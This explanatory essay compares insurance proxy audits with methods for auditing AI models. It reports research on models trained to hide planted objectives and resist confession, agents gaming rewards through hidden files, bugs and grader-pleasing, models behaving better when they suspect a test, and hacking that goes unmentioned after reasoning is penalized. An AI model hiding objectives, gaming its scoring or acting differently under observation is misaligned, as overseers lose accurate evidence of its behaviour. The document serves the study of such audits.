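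Yeom and colleagues also report that the model's predictions had an association of 0.65 with racial makeup, compared with 0.48 for actual crime rates. Even a sound model would show some increase, because actual crime rates include random variation that weakens their correlation with racial makeup, and predictions leave that variation out. Their conclusion that the model amplifies bias is therefore too strong.

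### A possible proxy and one that the model uses

Actuaries have a simpler check, which du Preez, Bennet and colleagues (2024) demonstrate in *From bias to black boxes*. They trained a classifier to predict drivers' gender from variables that a car insurer might use, such as marital status, credit score and how hard the driver brakes. It reached an AUC of 0.92 on synthetic data. They then shuffled one variable at a time among the drivers to see how much accuracy the classifier lost. Marital status, age and claim-free years were among the most revealing variables.

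They conclude that an accurate classifier "may imply" that other variables act as proxies. An accurate classifier shows that a pricing model could infer gender, but not that the model does so. In the bank example, a classifier could predict race perfectly from the zip code, whichever of the four rules the bank followed. The check is more informative when the classifier cannot predict gender. If the permitted variables contain no information about gender, no part of the price can be a proxy for it, although an auditor would have to try several classifiers before concluding that the variables contain none.

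AI researchers use a similar tool called a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, mentions probing activations for gender as a task for automated auditors. A language model that reads a loan application signed "Maria" will probably represent the applicant's gender somewhere, for example to choose the right pronoun. A successful probe would find that representation even if it had no effect on the loan decision. To test for influence, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

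*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tools for reading a network confuse the two. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by secret rules. For example, a model might see ten facts about a car and use only two of them to decide whether to buy it. Because the researchers chose the rules, they knew which facts mattered.

One popular tool, the logit lens, translates activations from the middle of the network into the words the model is tentatively predicting. In 80 of the car-buying models, which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variation in the tool's scores, and whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2%, so the scores mostly reflected what was in the question. Gradient methods, which estimate how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly, did far better. For the best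 of them, the fact's identity explained 3% of the variation and its role in the rule explained another 56%.

The practical gain from looking inside the models was modest. An AI auditor that saw ten of a model's decisions, without any explanations, predicted its other decisions with 75.0% accuracy. Accuracy was 79.7% with the best gradient method and 74.6% with the logit lens. When Zhong and colleagues had trained the models to explain their rules truthfully, an auditor that read the explanations was 81.8% accurate. An auditor that read explanations from models trained to give false ones was less accurate than the auditor that saw only decisions.

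### Audits of models with planted objectives

A secret rule about cars is much simpler than an objective that affects everything a model does. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide this. Four teams who had not been told the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One method in the 2025 study was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when answering as an assistant.

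Three successes out of four show that auditors can find such an objective, but not how reliably, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI auditor and the single model with 56. They planted 14 behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, or writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as successful if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

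The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. In this tool, a second AI wrote many different text openings for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

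An auditor can have accurate information about a model's internals and still not know what the model uses it for. In the model that cheated on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems. The auditor still asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for cheating.

Asking the model directly is also unreliable, because a model may lie or wrongly incriminate itself. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model with no planted objective. The model answered yes to several incriminating ones, including whether it had a hidden objective.

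It is also unclear how well planted faults represent those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may leave obvious traces, which would make the audits too easy. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities, and that across 19 small models, the logit lens revealed less about the planted behaviour in the more damaged ones.

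Wang and colleagues also planted three biases that come closer to the insurance problem. Their medical models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, chose aggressive treatment for young patients, or gave Asian patients low doses. Each test case had two versions, which differed only in whether they mentioned the relevant characteristic. These models respond to a characteristic stated in the text, as an insurer's model would if it had a field for race. To study proxies, researchers would need cases that leave out the patient's race but include a name or an address.

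### Both conditions in a large network

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing association and influence together in language models. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models. One was to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They found internal features that were 5 to 22 times as active when a model was pursuing a planted objective as when it was giving ordinary answers. When they suppressed these features, the behaviour disappeared.

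The features thus passed the tests for both association and influence, but they may not represent an objective. The researchers found them using answers that already promoted the dessert, so a feature for writing about desserts would also pass both tests. Suppressing such a feature would stop the model from promoting the dessert, regardless of what caused the promotion. Suppressing the features only while the model read the prompt had no effect, which fits this interpretation.

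*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines faults that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". This tests influence by editing the input, as researchers also do with reward models.

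They then described such edits to an AI and asked it to predict which would change the model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of planted faults. The tools' reports usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but rarely any link between them. In cases where the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's reports stated this explicitly only 0.6% of the time.

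Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted faults are easier to find because they show up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural fault is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out from the rest of the prompt, which the model also represents. The experiment excluded tools that alter activations because using them would come close to running the edit itself. Its negative result therefore applies only to methods that read a network without intervening in it.

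Developers who suspect a specific proxy can already test both conditions. If they think a reward model favours long answers, they can train a probe to find where it represents length, alter that representation and measure how the score changes. A large change would confirm that the model uses length, but no change would prove little because the network might also represent length elsewhere. Yeom and colleagues could guarantee that there was no proxy because they had a complete description of every possible part of a sum. Datta and colleagues say that their method could in principle treat a deep network as a program, but that the program would be prohibitively large.

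### Owners and models that resist the test

The early work also assumes that a model's owner cooperates with the test. In a companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta and colleagues assume that the owner provides accurate information and "does not act to evade the detection algorithm". An owner trying to evade it could rewrite the program so that each expression's influence stayed just below the minimum. An insurer has a financial reason to try this if a proxy makes its prices more accurate, so the regulator, not the insurer, should choose how to divide up the formula.

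An AI model may conceal a proxy even when its developer cooperates fully. In AuditBench, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had stronger training against confession. AuditBench's researchers trained for concealment on purpose, but concealment could also arise by accident. If developers retrain a model until a probe no longer detects a proxy, the model may still represent the proxy in a form the probe can't read. Developers can reduce this risk by holding some tests back until the model is finished.

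## A game-playing agent that learned to run right

Statistical tests for a proxy fail completely when the proxy and the intended objective always occur together. A well-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a version where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned points, 10 in all, so the reward was correct, but an agent that just ran to the right end would have scored equally well.

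### What the agent did when the coin moved

The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels, which varied in layout but always had the coin in the same position. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization.

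An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it quite often, because many coins lie along its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.5% for a crude policy that only ran and jumped to the right. They attribute the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters. They also describe a level in which the agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it.

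Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, so it may have been weakly attracted to the coin. Either way, a tester without a baseline would see 59% as partial success.

### The control test with two identical variables

Let C equal 1 if the agent reached the coin in a training level, and let E equal 1 if it reached the right end. A regression of points on E alone gives a coefficient of 10. If E were an ordinary perfect proxy, adding C would reduce that coefficient to 0. But C and E are equal in every training level, so all of these formulas fit the data perfectly:

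points = 10C + 0E

points = 0C + 10E

points = 5C + 5E

Any two coefficients that add up to 10 fit the data equally well. More data cannot narrow the choice, because the variance formula from the Illinois audit divides by the part of one variable that the other does not predict, and here that part is zero in every level.

The designers know that the coin earned the points, because they wrote the reward, but they don't know which goal the agent learned. To find out, they would have to study its movements instead of its points, in levels where the coin is somewhere else.

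Suppose the coin has moved in 2% of 10,000 test levels. The other 9,800 levels can't show which goal the agent pursues, so the effective sample is 200. If the agent gets the coin in 59% of those, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 66%. The test is inconclusive because that interval includes 55.5%, the rate a policy of running right would achieve. If the coin had moved in all 10,000 levels, the interval would run from 58% to 60%.

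Even 200 overstates the number of useful levels, because running right would collect the coin in more than half of them anyway. The two goals lead to different results in only about 90. The designers could test the agent much more efficiently by placing the coin where an agent running right would always miss it. If the agent then missed it in 20 levels out of 20, they could be fairly confident that it would collect fewer than 14% of such coins.

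### How many exceptions training needs

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and doing it in more levels reduced them further. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevented the problem in CoinRun.

Some other games need more exceptions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. Under ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. A game with keys and chests needed about the same share. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, exceptions in 1% of levels were enough.

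They also explain why a small share of exceptional levels may not be enough. Suppose the best possible score in any level is 1. A policy that always runs to the corner loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each exceptional level. If 2% of levels are exceptional, its average score is at most 0.02 below the best possible. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best, it may stop at this one. Rare exceptions are therefore a bigger problem in training than in a regression. With few exceptions, a regression gives a noisy estimate that is right on average, but training can produce an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

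### Building the missing cases

The main advantage that someone testing an AI model has over an insurance regulator is that they can create exceptions. A regulator can't give a customer a different race or a different past, and has to work with whatever variation exists among the insurer's customers. The AI tester can move a coin by making a small change to the program that generates the levels.

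Auditors of insurance prices can construct cases too, like the invented teacher in the Illinois quotes. They can use such profiles to establish what a price depends on, but not to judge whether it is justified, because that requires claims data and invented drivers have none. A CoinRun tester can both establish what the agent's behavior depends on and judge whether it is correct, because the game defines the correct reward in any level the tester builds.

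Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain this advantage mathematically. They study how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In a single fixed environment, infinitely many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Some differ only in their units, as when every reward is doubled or increased by 5. These lead to the same decisions in every environment, so a tester doesn't need to tell them apart. Others would lead to different decisions in other environments. Amin and Singh prove that a tester who can freely choose the environments can tell this second kind apart with a small number of experiments.

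The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that the tester can rearrange how actions lead from one state to another. Real agents make mistakes and can have mistaken beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. It then meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper constructs two models of the disease that agree on all the earlier data but favour opposite treatments for the new patients. An observer who knew the AI's goal perfectly still could not predict its choice. Similarly, an agent that runs past a coin may have failed to recognize it in an unfamiliar place.

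### Rival goals that nobody has named

Moving the coin can show that an agent doesn't pursue the coin, but not what it pursues instead. The right end of a CoinRun level also has a wall, so the agent might have learned to run to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time.

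The same network contained a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. An auditor who looked only at the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

Guessing which feature an agent has learned to pursue is also difficult. In another of the team's experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. For these agents, shape usually mattered more than colour.

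The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90% of the pairs held back for checking. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target. Brown and Young used these patterns to build a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model could help testers decide which rival goals to check, but in this experiment the researchers had chosen the colours and shapes themselves and so knew what to look for. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises tests of this kind because they generally assume that someone can list the possible goals in advance.

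Outside a game, that list would be very long, because so many things stay constant throughout training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. She always met friends in restaurants, so the assistant might learn to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings where she prefers them. The two goals lead to different actions once she wants video calls, but few testers in 2019 would have thought to put a pandemic on the list.

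### Searching for cases that separate the goals

One response is to have a program propose the rival goals. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels with the coin moved, without reward. Their algorithm then produced two reward functions that fitted the original training, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end. A person looked at a sample image for each and chose the coin. After further training on that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. An agent that pursued both goals, with no person choosing between them, got it in 65.4%. These are real gains, but the algorithm is proprietary, and it was given levels in which somebody had already moved the coin.

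A program can also look for the levels. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes earlier work by He and Dragan, in which a person drafts a reward function, the program looks for an unusual environment where the function would fail, and the person revises the function.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate the search during training. An adversary picks levels where the agent has high regret, meaning a large gap between its score and the best possible score, so nobody has to name the proxy. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more of those levels. The researchers prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. In the corner game, every version they tried worked when 1% of the original levels were exceptions, while ordinary training needed 10%. One version worked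 even without any exceptions at the start, provided the adversary could create them by editing levels.

The method is less reliable when the best possible score is unknown. In the game with keys and chests, one adversary had to estimate that score from the agent's attempts. It misidentified which levels mattered, and the agent did worse than under ordinary training. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels. CoinRun provides one automatically, but a reward for a chatbot's open-ended advice is most likely to be wrong in unusual cases.

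### Language models that learned to answer "A"

In an early example, Shah and colleagues showed a language model ten worked dialogues about arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it often asked "What's 6?" before answering.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close equivalent of CoinRun. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models with the correct answer always in position A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the positions shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B got 31% right, little better than guessing, and chose A 94% of the time. A copy trained on shuffled answers got 82% right. But larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate after the same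 biased training, so a model trained on perfectly correlated goals can learn the wrong one but doesn't always do so.

Some models could still do the mathematics. According to an AI judge, Qwen2.5 3B reached the correct solution in its reasoning but chose a wrong option on 66% of the questions. A check that compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer gave only 19%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Both figures were far higher than those for the copy trained on shuffled answers.

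To separate position from content, the researchers also constructed a case in which Qwen2.5 1.5B had to choose between a harmful action and honest work. The biased model chose the harmful action 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single prompt, but it rules out a general preference for harm. Further training with shuffled answers did not always remove the bias toward A. Two of the three copies of this model still chose A for about 84% of the questions in a small test on other subjects.

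The intended goal is harder to distinguish from the goal of doing whatever the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) rewards. Both goals lead to the same actions wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so adding more varied training tasks may not help tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

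Earlier trials that described only one party's preference had failed because models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. With opposed preferences, the method correctly identified whom three specially trained models aimed to please in a test on short programming tasks. The researchers then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted, at least in this task. But the researchers had to name the grader as a rival before writing the documents, and a model pursuing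 some other unintended goal might show no gap.

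## Language models and agents that game their scoring

Nobody knows the true size of the proxy effect in American credit scores, so nobody can check whether the FTC's control test measured it correctly. Researchers who study reward hacking can avoid this problem by building tasks in which they know both the measured reward and the true one, so they can see directly whether a model has gamed its scoring.

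### Shortcuts planted in text games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated file system containing shortcuts to 21 text games. In single-player games such as Wordle, a hidden file held the solution, or the game's source code had an exploitable bug. In two-player games, the player could read the opponent's instructions or write to a file that the opponent would see on every turn. The software checks every action against the list of planted shortcuts, so it needs no human or AI judge. Counts that depend on a judge are less complete. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

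The researchers tested 12 models, with five runs of three consecutive games in each setting. The table shows the share of runs in which a model used the shortcut at least once.

| Planted shortcut | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Exploiting the bug | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
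| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Writing to the opponent | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The overall average was 17.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug least often but wrote to its opponent most often, so a model's low rate on one shortcut is poor evidence that it will have a low rate on another.

In further experiments with five of the models, shortcuts generally became more common as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Forbidding hacking reduced it but did not end it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under this pressure.

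Three models also played runs of ten Wordle games, with a memory of the earlier games in each run. Once a model had read the hidden file, it almost always did so again. The model's memory of where the file is would explain this more simply than Roth and colleagues' description of hacking as "addictive". An auditor should count whole runs, not single games, because the games within a run are not independent.

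The automatic flags have two weaknesses. The software counts any reading of the hidden file as a hack, even if the player opened it while looking around and never used the solution. It also detects only the shortcuts that the researchers planted, so a model with a hack rate of 0% could have found a different shortcut.

### Questions with two answer keys

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and added a hint to half of them. The hint, such as an answer field in the question's metadata, always pointed to a wrong option. Only the hinted answer earned the measured reward on these questions, while the correct answer earned it on the others. The true reward always went to the correct answer.

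Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers and otherwise picks one of three wrong options at random. If it ignores the hints, its true reward averages 0.80 and its measured reward about 0.43. If it always follows them, its true reward averages 0.40 and its measured reward 0.90. A model that ignores the hints chooses the hinted option by accident about 7% of the time, so an auditor needs to know how often a model would choose that option without a hint.

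Biddulph and Carroll also built two less tidy settings. In one, simulated users asked about delusional ideas, and the measured reward favoured agreement only if the user trusted AI. In the other, the model had to connect two words through common phrases and then criticise its own answer. An AI grader read both, so the model could score higher by leaving flaws out of its criticism.

The model Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained in two ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed the network. In prompt optimization, a stronger model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Opus) repeatedly rewrote Qwen's standing instructions to find versions that earned more reward, without changing the network.

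An AI judge then checked for written signs of the shortcut. It read the instructions in the prompt optimization runs and the model's reasoning in the reinforcement learning runs. Among models that often took the shortcut, the instructions described it more consistently than the reasoning did. The AI judges agreed with human annotators on 88% of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 93%.

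The comparison somewhat favours prompt optimization, because the researchers deliberately chose shortcuts that a model can take without writing out its reasoning. In most of the optimization runs, they also asked the stronger model to look for ways to hack the reward, although the advantage seems to persist without that request.

Another AI then deleted the parts of the instructions that described the shortcut. The measured reward fell, the true reward rose, and the model hacked less. This is good evidence that the deleted instructions influenced the model's behaviour. But the researchers had told the editing AI which shortcut to remove, so its success doesn't show that it would recognise an unfamiliar one.

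### An audit with invented numbers

There appears to be no published insurance-style audit of such a model, but a set of hinted questions contains what one would need. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Name the permitted basis, which is the correct answer, and the shortcut, which is the hint.
2. Vary the shortcut alone. For every question, choose one wrong option in advance. Add a hint to that option in a random half of the questions, and measure how much more often the agent chooses it when the hint is there.
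3. Vary the permitted basis alone. Edit each question so that a different option becomes correct, leave any hint where it was, and check whether the agent chooses the new correct option.
4. Fix the tolerances before running the test. Here, the hint may change the agent's choices by at most 2 percentage points in either direction, and the agent must choose the new correct option at least 75% of the time.

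The tolerance applies in both directions because an agent that avoids hinted options is also using the hint. The table applies the three verdicts from the Illinois audit to four agents. The agents and all the figures are invented, and the intervals are 90% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Questions with a hint, and without | Chose the wrong option without a hint | Chose it with a hint | Effect of the hint, in points | Correct after the edit | Verdict |
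|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 each | 5.0% | 5.2% | 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | 85% | Pass |
| B | 5,000 each | 5.0% | 11.0% | 6.0 (5.1 to 6.9) | 80% | Fail |
| C | 300 each | 5.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 (−2.1 to 4.1) | 84% | Insufficient information |
| D | 5,000 each | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.1) | 0% | Fail |

Agent D refuses to answer anything. It would pass an audit that varied only the hint, which is why the third step is necessary.

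The auditor has an easier job here than in Illinois, where the result depended on a disputed measure of risk. An answer key defines the permitted basis, and random assignment removes the need to control for other variables. The auditor must still judge what shortcut rate is tolerable. A rate of 2% may be acceptable in a quiz, but it would mean 20,000 bad results in a million real tasks.

The same verdicts can be applied to the bug in Roth and colleagues' games. Each model played five games five times each, for about 25 runs. With a tolerance of 5%, 11 of the 12 models would fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which exploited the bug in about 2 of 25 runs, would get "insufficient information". No model could have passed, because even one that never exploited the bug in 25 runs could have a true rate of 11%. These verdicts assume that the runs are independent, which is doubtful for runs of the same game,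 so they may not extend to other games.

An auditor should also set a separate tolerance for each shortcut. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average rate in the study, 8.5%, but its rate was 0% for the hidden solution and 28% for the bug.

### A proxy that grows during training

An audit result for a model can go out of date because training changes the model in whatever direction earns more reward, whereas a price list stays the same while an auditor examines it.

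Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts at a task. The shortcut always earns the measured reward but achieves nothing, while honest attempts succeed, and earn both rewards, 60% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training makes each approach more or less common in proportion to its average reward. The ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts after t rounds is then:

ratio = (1/99) × (1/0.6)^t

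| Rounds of training | Shortcut rate | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.85 | 0.22 |

With a tolerance of 2% and enough data, the agent would pass before training and fail after five rounds, even though its measured performance had improved. If honest attempts succeeded only 20% of the time, the shortcut rate would reach 97% after five rounds. Real training is less regular than this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could replace the invented growth rate used here.

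A proxy can come apart from the intended objective in several ways. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, take a classification from Manheim and Garrabrant and illustrate it mainly with requests to coding agents:

- **Regressional:** the correlation holds under ordinary effort but weakens under pressure. An agent that tries very hard to make code fast may make it impossible to maintain.
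- **Extremal:** beyond some point, more of the proxy makes the true result worse. Asked to maximize test coverage, an agent writes tests that run every line of code and check nothing.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the objective have a common cause, which optimizing the proxy leaves unchanged. Careful programmers tend to write both correct code and tests for it, but adding tests without that care does not make code correct.
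- **Adversarial:** the optimizer actively exploits the gap, for example by extracting the expected output from the program that checks its work.

The categories overlap, since the empty tests could illustrate either the extremal or the causal kind, but they still help with planning an audit. An auditor can detect a causal failure at any stage by varying only the proxy and checking whether the true result improves. A regressional or extremal failure may not exist until training has gone far enough, so developers would have to repeat the audit on versions of the model saved during training. For the adversarial kind, they would also have to update the list of shortcuts, because a more capable agent may find new ones.

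Insurers face a milder version of this problem. If customers stop reporting small claims to keep a discount, their claims history becomes a worse guide to their risk. But the change happens over years, and the insurer can refit its prices to new data.

### A model that suspects a test

An insurer's pricing software normally gives an auditor the same quote it would give a customer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that AI models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. An audit of such a model may therefore show only how it behaves during audits.

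In an informal experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a planted shortcut, with or without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The figures come from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, if a test tolerated the shortcut in up to 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 could pass with the line and would fail without it.

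An auditor can also vary this cue and set a tolerance for the difference it makes. cheema (2026) asks for something similar in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. According to cheema, Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often the model seemed to recognise a test, but gives little or no estimate of how this changed its behaviour. Removing the line does not make a task look real, so a model may still suspect a test, and the 34% could be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

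*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. On peralice's own benchmark of planted shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice tried a public programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, because training may have made the model more honest in general or mainly better behaved around shortcuts that look planted.

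### Penalizing what a model writes about shortcuts

Developers often look for shortcuts in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

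According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to the frequency of words related to hacking. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop.

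If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement while the problem got worse.

Deleting race from a pricing model has a similar result, since prices still depend on race through other variables and the insurer may lack the records needed to test for this. A developer who penalizes reasoning also loses evidence, and results from Belenky and colleagues suggest how much. They studied recordings of agents that had cheated on command-line tasks. AI judges, set to flag 5% of honest runs by mistake, caught 62% of the cheating when they could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when they could see only its actions. A much smaller detector caught 83% with the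 reasoning and 23% when trained without it.

As a remedy, a developer can monitor a model's reasoning but leave it out of the reward, just as an insurer can keep data on race to test its prices but not use it to set them. Google cites the accidental run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The comparison is loose in other respects. Race is an input to the price, so deleting it has some effect. For the invented insurer, leaving out the forbidden attribute cut the gap between the two groups' average prices from 46 to 20.40, but in Google's run, shortcuts seem to have become more common. A regression without race also shifts weight to correlated variables arithmetically, without favouring concealment, whereas a penalty on reasoning directly favours versions of the model that take the shortcut without mentioning it.

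Written reasoning may also only describe a choice that the model would have made anyway, so removing the words would not change the choice. But when Biddulph and Carroll deleted the shortcut from their optimized instructions, the model hacked less, because those instructions had helped to cause the behaviour.
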